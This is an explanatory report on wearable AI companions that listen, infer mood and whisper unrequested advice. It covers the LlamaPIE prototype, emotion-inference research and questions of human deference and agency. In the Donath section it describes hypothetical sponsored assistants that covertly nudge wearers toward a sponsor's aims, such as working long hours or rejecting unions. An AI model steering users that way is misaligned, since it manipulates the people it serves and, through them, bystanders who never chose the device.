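# AI companions that listen, sense mood and advise: deference to machine advice and human agency

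## The scenario of a constant AI adviser

An AI companion is a personal AI system that takes in its user's surroundings and talks with or advises the user. Many are phone apps. Others are wearable devices, such as wristbands, pendants, watches, earpieces or glasses, with microphones and a link to a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies sell the wearable devices mostly as memory and organisation aids. Some writers worry about a more ambitious version that would follow its wearer's conversations, estimate the wearer's mood and give advice all day. They expect people to follow the advice by habit and eventually to voice the machine's judgements as their own.

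In one scenario, an employee who earns $80,000 has asked for $90,000 and wears an earpiece to the meeting about it. The manager mentions a tight budget and offers $83,000. The earpiece picks up both voices. Its software detects that the employee is talking faster and at a higher pitch than usual and labels this as stress, a step called emotion inference. A moment later the employee hears a quiet voice say, "I understand the constraints, so what would get us to eighty-seven?" This is proactive advice, because the employee did not ask for help. The employee pauses, then says the sentence aloud. The manager does not know that it came from software. The manager is a bystander, meaning someone whose speech the device processes even though they did not choose to use it.

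The line may well be a good one, but the concern is about how the wearer came to say it. A wearer who heard the line, remembered that a rival firm pays about $87,000 and decided to use it was taking advice in the ordinary way. Deference is accepting advice because of its source, without judging its content for oneself. The wearer defers if they repeat the line because the earpiece is usually right. The two cases look identical from across the desk. Deference is also common and often sensible. Most people, for example, defer to a pharmacist about doses.

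Agency is the capacity to form one's own judgements and aims and to act on them. In the meeting, it includes working out what one's work is worth and deciding when to push. Autonomy means governing one's life by values and reasons that are one's own. A person can exercise agency while their autonomy is in doubt. For example, an employee might bargain skilfully for a job with punishing hours, but want it only because their AI adviser had spent months talking up ambition and playing down family. How doubtful their autonomy is depends on what makes a value one's own, which philosophers dispute.

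### Two warnings and a canvass

In *Such good friends?* (2023), Judith Donath imagines a pleasant voice in the ear that reminds its wearer to drink water and helps choose gifts. She wrote the essay for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which had asked contributors how AI would have changed life by 2040. At a party, the voice supplies the names of a half-remembered acquaintance and their children, and suggests a remark when conversation lags. In difficult conversations, such as salary negotiations, it finds words that are more effective or less hostile, and it spares the wearer the stress of thinking the matter through alone.

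The wearer can switch the voice off at any time, but Donath expects that few will want to. People will learn to pause before speaking so the cue can arrive, and unaided conversation will become rare outside a small circle of family and close friends. Elsewhere it will feel like "a social nakedness", unpolished and a little embarrassing. Once the manager has an earpiece too, an employee who goes without one gives up an advantage, whatever they think of the technology.

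Donath acknowledges that whispered cues might show an exhausted mother how to soothe a screaming baby, or help a troubled family through an argument. Rich and powerful people have long had confidants to give them good lines and timely hints, and cheap assistants would give everyone else the same advantage. That matters a lot in the salary case, where the employer may negotiate pay every month and the employee once in several years.

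A human confidant does not report back to a company, but Donath points out that every exchange with an artificial one gives its provider data on which phrases, tones and timings persuade people. Donath expects the best coaches to be too expensive for most people without sponsors, and imagines an employer supplying an assistant that improves concentration while nudging staff to work long hours and reject unions. In interface design, an "agent" is software that acts for the computer in its dealings with people. Donath fears that the wearer will take over this role and carry a sponsor's messages to friends and colleagues.

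Most of this argument is about who pays, and a different business model might answer it. Donath mentions certified independent assistants, for the few who can afford them. But Donath also claims that such persuasive power endangers free will and autonomy even when the assistant aims to benefit its user. That claim is harder to answer, and the essay gives it only one sentence. It needs much more discussion, which it has received elsewhere, for instance in Scott Alexander's short story about a whispering earring whose advice is always good.

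Louis Rosenberg (2026), a virtual-reality pioneer and chief scientist at the company Unanimous AI, used control theory to examine the same future in an essay for the same center. A tool takes in human input and amplifies it. Rosenberg's example is the bicycle, after Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a bicycle for the mind. It makes the rider faster and leaves the rider in charge. A prosthetic, in Rosenberg's sense, also takes input from its user, but its output acts back on the user in real time, so that person and device behave as one coupled system. Rosenberg expects a body-worn assistant that would track where its wearer is, who is with them and what they are trying to achieve, and would whisper advice without being asked. The one in control could then be the wearer, the AI, the company that deployed it, or some unclear mixture of them.

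The distinction is useful, though less sharp than Rosenberg makes it. A car's navigation system also senses what the driver does and responds with spoken directions, yet few people regard it as a threat to human agency. The driver chooses the destination and will usually find out if the route was bad. An adviser in a salary negotiation helps set the goal itself, such as whether $87,000 is enough, and the wearer may never learn whether a different reply would have worked better. Rosenberg's larger worry is that such a system could adjust its words according to how the wearer reacts, which simple navigation does not do.

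The best-known attempt to find out how widely people who study technology share the two critics' concern came from the Pew Research Center and Elon University. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports answers from 540 technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists on whether, by 2035, AI-powered systems would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of these respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

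Those percentages describe only the people who replied. The sample was not random; the organisers invited experts from a database and call the exercise nonscientific. It ran from June 29 to August 8, 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The respondents' reasons are more informative than the split. Pessimists argued that the companies and governments behind these systems have little incentive to hand over control, and that people prize convenience and will let opaque systems decide for them. Optimists argued that customers will abandon products that take control away, and that regulation and digital literacy will catch up. Jeremy Foote, a computational social scientist, found it hard to imagine people giving up their agency and expected them to exercise it in new places.

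Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, observed that people can override a search engine's defaults but mostly don't. His answer shows a gap in the canvass's question, which asked about design, while deference depends on how people use the controls they have. An earpiece with a large, obvious off switch would count as easy to control, but everything Donath's essay describes could still happen to its wearers.

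### What was on sale by late 2026

Amazon's Bee comes closest to the scenario in its maker's claims. According to Fortune's *Amazon goes shopping for an AI wearable* (2025), Bee's website promised something that "feels less like a tool and more like a trusted companion" when Amazon bought the startup in 2025. Rosenberg uses much the same contrast as a warning. The latest wearable model, the Bee Frontier, went on sale on October 15, 2026. *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option* (Rao, 2026) reports that it costs $74.99 and has two microphones, a button to control them and a light that shows when it is listening, but no display. It also has no speaker. *Bee Here Now* (Siegler, 2026), an enthusiastic user's account, describes a device that only listens and then puts summaries and suggested actions in a phone app. It identified Siegler's family members without being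 told who they were, and its summary of a conversation with a bartender supported Siegler's side of a dispute over a hotel bill.

Amazon says Bee learns from conversations, emails, calendars and health data. A feature called Daily Insights reports "trends in how you're feeling" and shifts in relationships, and it recommends personal goals. Bee therefore claims to track mood and gives unrequested advice, but it does both in writing and after the event. An employee who wore one to the salary meeting would get a summary afterwards and perhaps a draft of the follow-up email. T3's *Amazon is turning Bee's wearable into a proactive 'second brain'* reports that co-founder Maria de Lourdes Zollo plans to make it more proactive. Bee can also recommend purchases, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Launches New Bee 'Personal AI' Devices That Listen to Conversations* (2026), and a paid subscription links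 it to Amazon's shop. An adviser owned by a retailer has the sort of divided interest that Donath described, although this is no evidence that Amazon slants the advice.

Apple has been more cautious. Its Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4 have two listening features, both of which the wearer must turn on. Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of nearby speech as text when the wearer double-presses the watch's crown. Siri Recap takes notes on conversations through the day and summarizes them briefly. Apple presents both as memory aids, and neither tells the wearer what to say. Apple also takes the opposite approach to mood from Amazon, removing content that suggests a conversation's tone before a condensed transcript leaves the phone for Apple's servers.

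The two features reached developers in a test version on November 3, 2026 (Snell, 2026, *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta*). In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026) describes wearing the watch over Thanksgiving weekend and in a café. Although Apple's documentation describes a preference for conversations in which the wearer takes part, the watch summarised a barista's conversations with other customers, which Cox had not consciously heard, and a therapy session that Cox's partner was having. The software also evidently misinterprets some of what the microphones pick up, since Tangermann (2026), in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, reports that the watch worn by Victoria Song, a reviewer at The Verge, summarised TikTok videos as if they were events in Song's life.

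Smart glasses already have the hardware to whisper advice to their wearers. Meta sells a range from $299 with cameras, an array of microphones and open-ear speakers, and advertises "an all-day AI assistant". Meta (2025) had earlier described glasses as the only form of device that lets an AI see and hear what the wearer does and talk with them throughout the day. In practice, the assistant answers when the wearer calls it up, for instance with a button. Meta did not claim in its launch announcement that the glasses read mood, though one of its patent filings covers the idea. Smart glasses are also the devices with a proven market. People had bought more than two million pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses by early 2026, according to Scientific American's *AI's next battleground is your body*.

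A startup sells the Friend pendant for company rather than note-taking. Its 2025 advertisements in the New York subway attracted graffiti such as "get real friends". Campbell (2026), in *That AI Wearable You Don't Like Just Got Worse*, reported that a new version in July 2026 added updated AI models and a speaker, which makes spoken advice possible. It is unconfirmed whether the pendant starts conversations or estimates mood. Fried (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions*, reported that Meta had announced the Muse Charm, which would put its assistant on a keychain. A leaked Meta memo schedules internal tests of a pendant by spring 2027, according to The Decoder's *Meta's leaked memo reveals AI pendant, supersensing glasses and enterprise wearables strategy*.

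All-day listening is already available for $75. Some products also produce automatic summaries or unrequested written suggestions, and at least one company claims its product tracks how the wearer feels. In the salary example, a device follows a live conversation, estimates stress as it happens and delivers an unrequested sentence in time for the wearer to use it. Amazon, Apple and Meta do not advertise this combination, but researchers have built part of it in a prototype called LlamaPIE, which plays short prompts into the ear during conversation. The social effects Donath predicts are still forecasts. There are early signs that some people want this kind of help. Cox describes people who record their dates and have an AI analyse the transcript, though they get the analysis after the date is over.

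### Four claims

The concern is really four claims, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

1. Devices can sense enough to advise well in the moment. In the salary meeting the software has to separate two voices, tell stress from excitement and find a gap in which to speak. Engineers can measure how often it fails.
2. People defer to the advice. An experimenter can test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it anyway.
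3. People come to speak for the machine. Such a person is a mouthpiece, someone who voices a machine's words or judgements as their own without having assessed them. Testing this means supplying the words and then finding out what the speakers believe and what their listeners notice.
4. All this costs people agency. Part of the claim is empirical, for instance whether wearers get worse at judging a fair salary unaided. The rest is philosophical, because someone has to say what the wearer would have lost if the advice had been good every time.

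In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false. A wearer can defer to a device that senses badly, and deferring will then do more harm. A wearer can also repeat a supplied sentence while fully understanding and endorsing it, as a press officer may do with a prepared statement. Deference need not reduce agency overall. Someone who freezes in front of managers might ask for a raise only because the earpiece is in, and by any ordinary standard that person has acted on their own aim.

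The list does not include sponsors, and all four claims could be true of an adviser that nobody had paid to influence anyone. If a company slanted the advice, deference would be more dangerous, and a mouthpiece would spread the slant to other people.

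## How a wearable listens and decides when to speak

An earpiece that suggests a line during a salary negotiation has to turn sound into words, work out who said them and connect them with what it has stored about the wearer. It then has to decide whether to speak, and say something short enough to take in while the other person waits. *LlamaPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that does all of this, whispering one to three words through a bone-conduction headset that leaves the ears open. The prototype runs on an Apple computer rather than in the cloud, and does not consider the wearer's mood.

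### From sound to script

LlamaPIE's speech recogniser transcribes sound in blocks of 960 milliseconds. A second program works out where one speaker stops and another starts, a process called diarization. The result is a transcript divided by speaker, with a marker for each half second of silence. The language models that produce the advice receive only this transcript, so any mistakes in it carry over into their input.

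Some of those mistakes are hard to spot. In *REMORA*, a paper on a memory aid, Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) added noise to recordings of people reading English aloud. As the noise increased, the share of words that the recogniser got wrong rose from 5.7% to 10.6%, but it almost never left a word out and instead wrote a different one. A simulated echo, like that of an ordinary room, raised the error rate about as much. A reader can notice a gap in a transcript, but if the manager offers $83,000 and the transcript has $93,000, the sentence still makes sense, and the earpiece may advise an employee who wanted $90,000 to accept.

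Conversation is harder to transcribe than speech read aloud because people interrupt each other. *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to transcribe Mandarin conversations recorded by glasses with four microphones. The error rate also penalised speech credited to the wrong person. The best entry had an error rate of 5.2% for two speakers and 28% for meetings of three to eight, while every other entry was above 48% on the meetings. On a separate task, the best system correctly answered 93% of multiple-choice questions about the meetings, so software can apparently make many transcription errors and still follow the gist. This is less reassuring for LlamaPIE because it often whispers names and dates.

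A wearable can also give unneeded advice when it attributes words to the wrong person. *WSCoach* (2025) describes smart glasses that play a sound when the wearer uses a word they are trying to give up. The glasses sometimes reacted when an experimenter said the word, because they could not tell the two voices apart. Extra microphones help with this. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Channel Differential ASR for Robust Wearer Speech Recognition on Smart Glasses*, used several to separate the wearer's speech from other people's, and cut word errors by up to 18% compared with a conventional method.

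In a café the device must also work out which voices belong to the wearer's conversation. Hu, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Hearing Assistants that Isolate Egocentric Conversations*, start from the wearer's own voice, which is usually the loudest. People in a conversation take turns and seldom overlap for long, while people at the next table speak without regard to the wearer's pauses. The software keeps the voices whose timing fits the wearer's turns and suppresses the rest. It picked the right partner in 80% to 92% of turns and an outsider in about 2%. The method assumes that the wearer is taking part, so it would not help a device follow a conversation the wearer only overhears.

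### The wearer's file

LlamaPIE also has a "memory", a short text with a profile of the wearer and two recent events. The researchers supply it, and the system does not update it from what it hears. In one invented example, an environmental engineer giving a talk about a trip to a marine reserve mentions going with a neighbour. The system whispers the neighbour's name, "Liu Lin", and the engineer uses it in the next sentence.

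Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, rebuilt the design and measured how much the memory matters. At moments that called for a hint, the system produced exactly the expected one 29% of the time with the right profile, 5% without a profile, and 4% with somebody else's. These figures understate how useful the hints are, since a near-synonym counts as wrong. A wrong profile scored about the same as none, but it could be much worse for the wearer, who would hear a wrong name in the same calm voice as a right one.

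An out-of-date profile is a more likely problem than a stranger's profile, but neither team tested one. The employee might have told the device in spring that money mattered most, then decided they would rather have Fridays off. Most of the profile would still be accurate, so the advice would sound well informed, but it would wrongly put money first.

### Whether to speak

LlamaPIE uses two language models. At every silence marker, the smaller one estimates whether the wearer needs help. If the estimate is high enough, the other model, which is about eight times larger, either writes one to three words or stays silent. The small model uses little enough computation to run continuously, and using both models cuts processing time by at least 64% compared with a single large model.

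There was no large collection of conversations in which someone receives whispered help, so Chen and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write almost 8,900 dialogues to train both models. Each began with a profile and two events, some of them from existing datasets. Claude then invented a situation and wrote the conversation, including hesitations and about four whispers. The researchers told Claude to make the help valuable and unobtrusive, among other things, and in some dialogues the wearer ignores it. During training, the researchers also corrupted a few percent of the words to imitate speech-recognition errors.

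This was a sensible way to work around the shortage, but the small model learned to match Claude's predictions of when people would want help, and real people may want it at other times or not at all.

The small model reproduced those moments with precision and recall of about 75% on the test dialogues. Precision is the share of its interventions that were called for, and recall is the share of the moments calling for help at which it intervened. So if a wearer needed help 100 times, the model would intervene at about 75 of those moments and miss about 25, and it would also intervene about 25 times when it should have kept quiet. Precision and recall both rise to about 90% if a whisper one turn early or late counts as correct.

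Chen and colleagues also report accuracy above 93%. But only 12% of pauses in Talukder and Haque's version of the data called for a hint, so a device that never spoke would be right 88% of the time.

Designers can make the device speak less often. Talukder and Haque's version gave 3,682 hints at its normal setting, 23.5% of them at moments when it should have stayed silent. A stricter setting reduced these false alarms but also lost some of the good hints. A missed hint leaves the wearer where they would have been without the device, while a needless one interrupts them in front of their manager. The timing also may not carry over to real life, since on recordings of real meetings a trained model did only about as well as a baseline that used observable metadata.

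Other groups have treated the decision to speak as a task of its own. *EgoVoice* (2026) covers spoken help for jobs such as assembling furniture, where the assistant follows the wearer's view and must choose whether to speak, when, and what to say. In a related competition, a program watches video from the wearer's viewpoint and decides about every eight seconds whether to interrupt or stay silent. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026), an entry in that competition, got much better results by separating deciding whether to speak from writing the advice, which supports the same split in LlamaPIE.

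A device could also adjust its timing to the wearer's reactions. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against assuming that every dismissal reflects a lasting preference or that every accepted suggestion helped. The second mistake seems more serious here. An employee who repeats the whispered line has accepted it, but that is weak evidence that the line was good.

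A wearable may repeat itself if its script leaves out its own whispers. Suppose the engineer pauses, hears "Liu Lin" and stays quiet for another second. The script still shows a speaker who has stopped short of a name, so the models produce the name again. Chen and colleagues fixed this by writing each whisper back into the script. On 100 recorded mock interviews, a small model that could not see earlier whispers triggered 530 times, while one that could see them triggered 222 times. The larger model blocked most of the extra triggers, leaving 105 whispers in the first case and 101 in the second. But when the researchers had not trained the larger model to stay silent, it let all 530 through.

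### The delay of a two-word whisper

Advice is useless if the conversation has moved on, and the published speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the speaking rate in the training dialogues, a 960-millisecond block holds about three words, or perhaps four tokens. Adding a silence marker brings the total to five tokens.

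| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Recognise one block of speech | 20 ms |
| Tell the speakers apart | 6 ms |
| Small model reads five tokens, at 38.7 a second | 129 ms |
| Large model writes two words and an end marker, at 14.2 tokens a second | 211 ms |
| Turn the words into speech | 37 ms |
| Total | about 0.4 s |

This assumes that the steps run one after another and that each word is a single token, though an unusual name might take several tokens, at 70 milliseconds each. It also leaves out the time the large model takes to process its input.

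Computation is the smaller part of the wait, however. The system can't process the last words before a pause until their block of sound is full, which takes up to 0.96 seconds. Playing a two-word whisper takes about 0.7 seconds more, and a Bluetooth link adds 10 to 30 milliseconds, according to Hu and colleagues. Altogether, the wearer hears the end of the whisper 1.1 to 2.1 seconds after they or the other person stopped talking. That is fast enough to be usable, but the wait makes it plausible that people will learn to pause for the cue, as Donath predicts.

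### Fifteen people and a memory test

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 15 people in mock interviews and trivia conversations. Each participant spent three to five minutes memorising a text, either on a dense subject such as quantum mechanics or about the life of a fictional person. Someone then asked them one easy and two difficult questions about it in a casual conversation. Everyone first did this without help, then repeated it on new topics with LlamaPIE and with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model they could consult on a web page. The order of the two assisted rounds was random.

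| Condition | Correct answers | Average time before answering | Rated disruption, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 37.0% | 3.3 s | not applicable |
| LlamaPIE, unasked | 86.7% | 4.9 s | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, on request | 88.9% | 13.4 s | 4.7 |

With three questions each, the two kinds of help differed in accuracy by about one answer in 45. They differed much more in how they disrupted the conversation. Whispers added 1.6 seconds to the average reaction time, in the middle of the estimate above, while consulting GPT-4o added ten. Five participants also tried GPT-4o by voice. They took 11.7 seconds on average and found this even more disruptive, because the other person could hear them asking. On average, participants said they were content with the number of whispers or wanted slightly more.

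Participants always did the task without help first, so practice may explain a little of the improvement, but hardly 50 percentage points. For a study of its size, it is convincing evidence that a machine can discreetly remind someone of a forgotten fact in time to use it.

This result covers only questions with correct answers, which the participants had read minutes earlier. A whisper could jog their memory, and they had some chance of noticing if it was wrong. Nothing the employee in the salary meeting has read settles whether to ask for $87,000. If the real choice is between more money and shorter hours, the right answer depends on what the employee cares about, and an experimenter could not score it without first deciding what the employee ought to want.

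The study also cannot separate deference from recognition, because it included no deliberately wrong whispers. Someone who repeated every whisper without thinking would have scored about as well as someone who checked each one against memory.

### VisionClaw and SpeechLess

Two systems from 2026 have had longer trials, and neither gives unrequested advice. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects Ray-Ban Meta glasses to Google's Gemini model and to OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks on a computer. The glasses send sound and about one picture a second throughout a session, but the system acts only when the wearer speaks to it. In a laboratory test with 12 people, it was 13% to 37% faster than systems that could only watch or only act.

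Four of the researchers then used it in their daily lives, for an average of 14 active days each and 555 requests in total. They used it to shop, look things up and deal with email while brushing their teeth. Because the glasses were already listening, one researcher could decide to save a conversation after it had begun. As the system gathered more personal data, the researchers asked it more questions that depended on their past.

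The median response took 12.2 seconds. That delay hardly matters to someone adding soap to a shopping list, and the researchers found waiting less stressful than with a phone in hand, but it would be too long for advice during a negotiation. Without a screen, they often could not tell whether a task was still running or had silently failed, and one compared giving a command to a "lottery". They relied on the system for small tasks but checked important emails and purchases on a screen, which is some evidence that constant use does not lead straight to blind trust. But the four researchers had built the system and knew how it failed, so other users may be less wary.

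In *SpeechLess*, Kim, Jadeja and colleagues (2026) had eight people wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses for a week and found that participants avoided talking to them in libraries, lectures and offices, even when they wanted help. Their system lets the wearer say less. At a familiar bus stop, the wearer can shorten "When does the next M11 bus arrive?" to "bus?", or silently press a button, and the software fills in the rest from stored records of what the wearer asked before, and where. It works on demand rather than listening all day, partly because continuous video drained the glasses' battery in under half an hour.

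In a laboratory test with 18 people wearing headsets, the SpeechLess software misjudged what wearers wanted more often when they said less. It answered 95% of full questions correctly, 87% of shortened ones and 83% of silent ones. Silent requests were the fastest, at 2.4 seconds, but one participant found them the hardest to use because they couldn't steer the system's reasoning. When its confidence is low, SpeechLess shows its guess and asks for a yes or no.

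Thirteen other people used a phone version for a week, and 63% of their diary entries favoured the shortened or silent modes for public or routine use. Because they were holding phones, this is weak evidence about wearing such a device. The week also exposed a problem with memory, as the software sometimes got wrong whether a question like "What is this?" was about the object in view or something the user had said about it earlier. SpeechLess handles one kind of outdated memory by looking up current bus times before it repeats an old answer, but it can't look up whether the wearer has changed their mind.

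### People who need the help most

For someone with memory loss, a device like this may support agency more than it threatens it. Jawaid and colleagues point out that people in early decline tend to lose the details of recent conversations first, but can often still act on those details when reminded. REMORA, their memory aid, runs on an ordinary phone or in a web browser. It records conversations with consent and answers questions such as when an appointment is or where a document went. It can also offer a reminder unasked, but only when its confidence that the reminder will help is high enough.

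REMORA has unusually careful safeguards against mistakes because its users would struggle to catch them. Someone who can't remember what the doctor said will probably believe a plausible but made-up account of it. REMORA is therefore meant to answer only from stored records, to say so when it has none, and to show the original passage beside its summary. Showing the passage matters because an answer can match the record and still be wrong if the device misheard the conversation.

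Ten people with self-reported memory difficulties tried REMORA in staged conversations. Direct questions usually worked and short answers were easiest to use, but noise and overlapping speech caused problems. Jawaid and colleagues have not yet measured how often REMORA correctly declines to answer, so its main safeguard is unproven. In a separate survey of 50 people, 92% were at least slightly worried about privacy, yet 64% said yes or maybe to an assistant that listens with consent.

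Chen and colleagues suggest that whispered help could also serve people with autism or social anxiety who struggle to read social cues, though they did not test this. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a paper on stereotypes in AI advice, cites earlier research in which autistic participants preferred a chatbot to a human for advice about communication at work. They liked its structured answers and earnest tone, though some found that it jumped to wrong conclusions about them.

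Here the device tells the wearer how to behave instead of reminding them of a fact they once knew, so somebody has to decide what counts as behaving well. *NeuroBridge* (2025) argues that most such tools treat autism as a deficit and train autistic people to fit the majority's norms. Its own system instead helps non-autistic people understand autistic ways of communicating. *Inclusive Employment Pathways* (2025), a study of autistic software engineers, proposes a compromise in which a wearable explains a social cue as it happens and leaves the response to the wearer. In the salary meeting, it might report that the manager sounds hesitant without suggesting a reply. That would leave more of the judgement to the employee, provided the device had read the manager correctly.

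## How mood is inferred from voice and body signals

A device that tells its wearer a manager sounds hesitant has little more than the manager's voice to go on. It may have more data about the wearer, such as their pulse, the sweat on their wrist and sometimes their eye movements. These signals are only indirect evidence of emotion, and software can infer some things about a person's feelings from them much better than others.

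### What the sensors pick up

Strong emotion changes a person's breathing and tightens the muscles around the voice box, so someone who is frightened or excited tends to speak faster, louder and at a higher pitch. Software can measure pitch, pace and loudness many times a second. It can also detect sighs and laughter, and it gets word choice from the transcript.

A watch measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back, which changes with each beat. This gives the heart rate and heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats. Variability tends to rise as a person relaxes, because the nerves that calm the body also make the heart speed up and slow down with each breath. Some wristbands pass a tiny current across the skin, which conducts electricity better when the sweat glands are active. Cameras can follow facial movements, although smart glasses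 have a much better view of the person the wearer is talking to than of the wearer's own face.

All of these signals respond to other things too. Stairs and coffee raise the heart rate, and people talk louder in a noisy café.

To estimate mood from voice and body signals, engineers cut recordings into short windows, label each one and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A label can be the name of an emotion, such as anger, or a pair of ratings for how pleasant the feeling is (valence) and how worked up the person is (arousal).

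An employee thrilled by an offer of $83,000 and one dismayed by it may both have a racing heart and rapid speech. Arousal is high in both, and only the pleasantness of the feeling differs. A device can therefore detect the state of the body correctly and still misidentify the emotion.

Al Ghoul (2026), in *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, trained models on one-minute segments of pulse data from wristbands. Participants took a stressful maths test and also relaxed on a virtual-reality beach. For people whose data the model had not seen, a fairly simple neural network classified arousal as high or low with 70% accuracy, and pleasantness with 69%. But the maths test was both more arousing and less pleasant than the beach, so a model could get much of its pleasantness score just by detecting arousal. The similar scores therefore don't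 show that a pulse reveals both equally well. A model that relied on arousal would misread a thrilled employee, whose arousal is high but pleasant.

### What the labels record

A model learns to reproduce its labels, so its output means whatever the labels meant. In acted recordings, the label is the emotion the actor tried to portray. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that research on faces has relied on posed expressions and has confused three questions: what people's faces do when they feel something, how accurately others read the feeling, and how others react to a face regardless of what the person feels. Posed faces can help answer the last question but are of little use for the first. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, also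 found that professional actors used varied expressions rather than stereotyped ones.

In other datasets, observers listen to a clip and say which emotion they hear. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that accept speech as input, using 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages. Without extra training, the models were worse than purpose-built classifiers at choosing the single accepted label, and their results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. But they were better at reflecting disagreement between people. For example, if six listeners hear frustration in a clip and four hear nothing in particular, a model can reflect that split by dividing its answers in a similar way, which a single label of "frustrated" cannot do.

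That ability is useful for a device that tells people how they come across. An employee may well want to know that they sound annoyed, even if they are not. The ability is weaker support for a device that tells people they are annoyed, because listeners have no access to the feeling either.

Models may also score highly by using the words alone. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) points out that earlier benchmarks did not test whether models use tone of voice or just rely on the transcript, and introduces one that does. This matters when words and tone conflict. If the manager says "I'd love to get you there" in a tone that means no, a model that relies on the words will label the remark as warm.

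Self-reports come closest to what a wearer means by "how I feel", but researchers can collect them only occasionally. Al Ghoul's participants answered questionnaires between six-minute phases, so each answer covered several minutes of changing signals.

Self-reports can also differ from body signals. After the maths test, a component of heart-rate variability that researchers associate with relaxation rose by 44% on the virtual beach and by 109% when a diffuser added a beach scent, a statistically significant difference. Yet participants rated their relaxation at 7.7 out of 10 with the scent and 7.3 without it, a gap that could easily be chance. Al Ghoul concludes that scent can relax people subconsciously. But people may also breathe differently when something smells pleasant, which changes this measure directly. A watch that displayed "you are much more relaxed today" would be presenting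 the first explanation as a fact.

Many stress researchers label recordings by the task people were doing instead of how they felt. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) used recordings of people doing office-style work, some of it with interruptions. It labelled the interrupted work as high stress, then checked that its results held up when that work was labelled low stress. This was a sensible check, but a model trained this way learns to recognise conditions that researchers expect to be stressful, so someone who enjoys being busy would get the same label as someone close to tears.

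### The argument about faces

The classic objection to emotion inference is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on facial movements by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They reasoned that an observer could infer anger from a scowl only if angry people reliably scowled and people who scowled were mostly angry rather than, say, concentrating. Both patterns would also have to hold across cultures and situations.

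The review found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But they also express those emotions in many other ways, and the same movement can accompany several emotions or none. So a scowl is some evidence of anger, but software that reports "angry" whenever it detects one will often be wrong. The same applies to voices, since a person may speak fast because they are anxious or because they are in a hurry.

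One reply is that the older research looked at too few people and too few emotions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) recorded how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 evocative videos. The participants reported at least 21 distinct kinds of emotional experience, and their average facial response to a video predicted their average experience of it with high accuracy. Facial movements had largely the same meaning across these cultures, although many expressions were subtler in Japan.

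This is good evidence against the view that expressions are mostly arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that a wearable can infer one person's mood at one moment, and the same study found that individuals varied a lot. Some of that variation reflected real differences in what they felt, which a device could use. But averaging over many viewers removes individual quirks that would still affect the software's inference about a single manager.

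Other researchers doubt that named emotions are the right thing to look for. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, work from the theory that facial movements reflect how a person appraises a situation, for example as unexpected, and that observers infer the emotion from those appraisals. If that is right, a device might do better to report that the manager seemed surprised by a figure than to choose between "angry" and "afraid". Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, add that people express emotion with the whole body and over time, which a still photograph of a face can't capture.

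The hardest problem for an adviser may be that people have motives for showing or hiding what they feel. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that whether an emotion has an expression depends on the costs and benefits, over human evolution, of showing it to others. Some emotions, such as envy and regret, seem to have no distinctive facial expression at all. People also control their expressions on purpose. An employee disappointed by an $83,000 offer has good reason to keep a straight face, and a manager with money to spare has good reason to sound as though the budget is fixed. Expressions may therefore be least informative in the negotiations where people most want help reading them.

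### Testing on strangers

Heart rate and sweat are harder to fake than a smile, which is one reason to prefer them as signs of mood. But bodies differ, so a device that works well on the people in its training data may fail on a new customer. Researchers usually check for this by training a model on everyone except one person, testing it on that person, and repeating the process for each person.

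*Synheart Capacity* tested stress detection on 21 people and reported an average balanced accuracy of 70%. This measure gives equal weight to stressed and unstressed periods, so guessing would score 50%. Individual scores ranged from 51% to 98%.

*Volatile Organic Compounds for Stress Detection* (2025) added low-cost gas sensors to the usual measurements and tested 24 people. Accuracy was 77% when the model had been trained on other data from the same people, but 65% for new people. It was 94% for one participant and 39% for another, whose readings would have been more accurate if reversed. Heart rate was the most useful single signal, while skin conductance alone reached only 58%. In *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025), average accuracy for new people varied with the task, from 71% on stress and exercise data to 63% on exam data and 50% on mental workload data.

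Some tests look better, such as the one in *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025), where most methods classified about 88% of cases correctly. But data from the motion sensor alone did just as well as data from all the sensors together, and better than the physiological signals alone. The paper suggests that careful processing of the motion data may be the reason. Another possible reason is that people moved differently during the stressful tasks, in which case the model may have learned to recognise the tasks rather than stress. In a harder version of the test with three categories, accuracy was below 64% for three of the 21 people tested.

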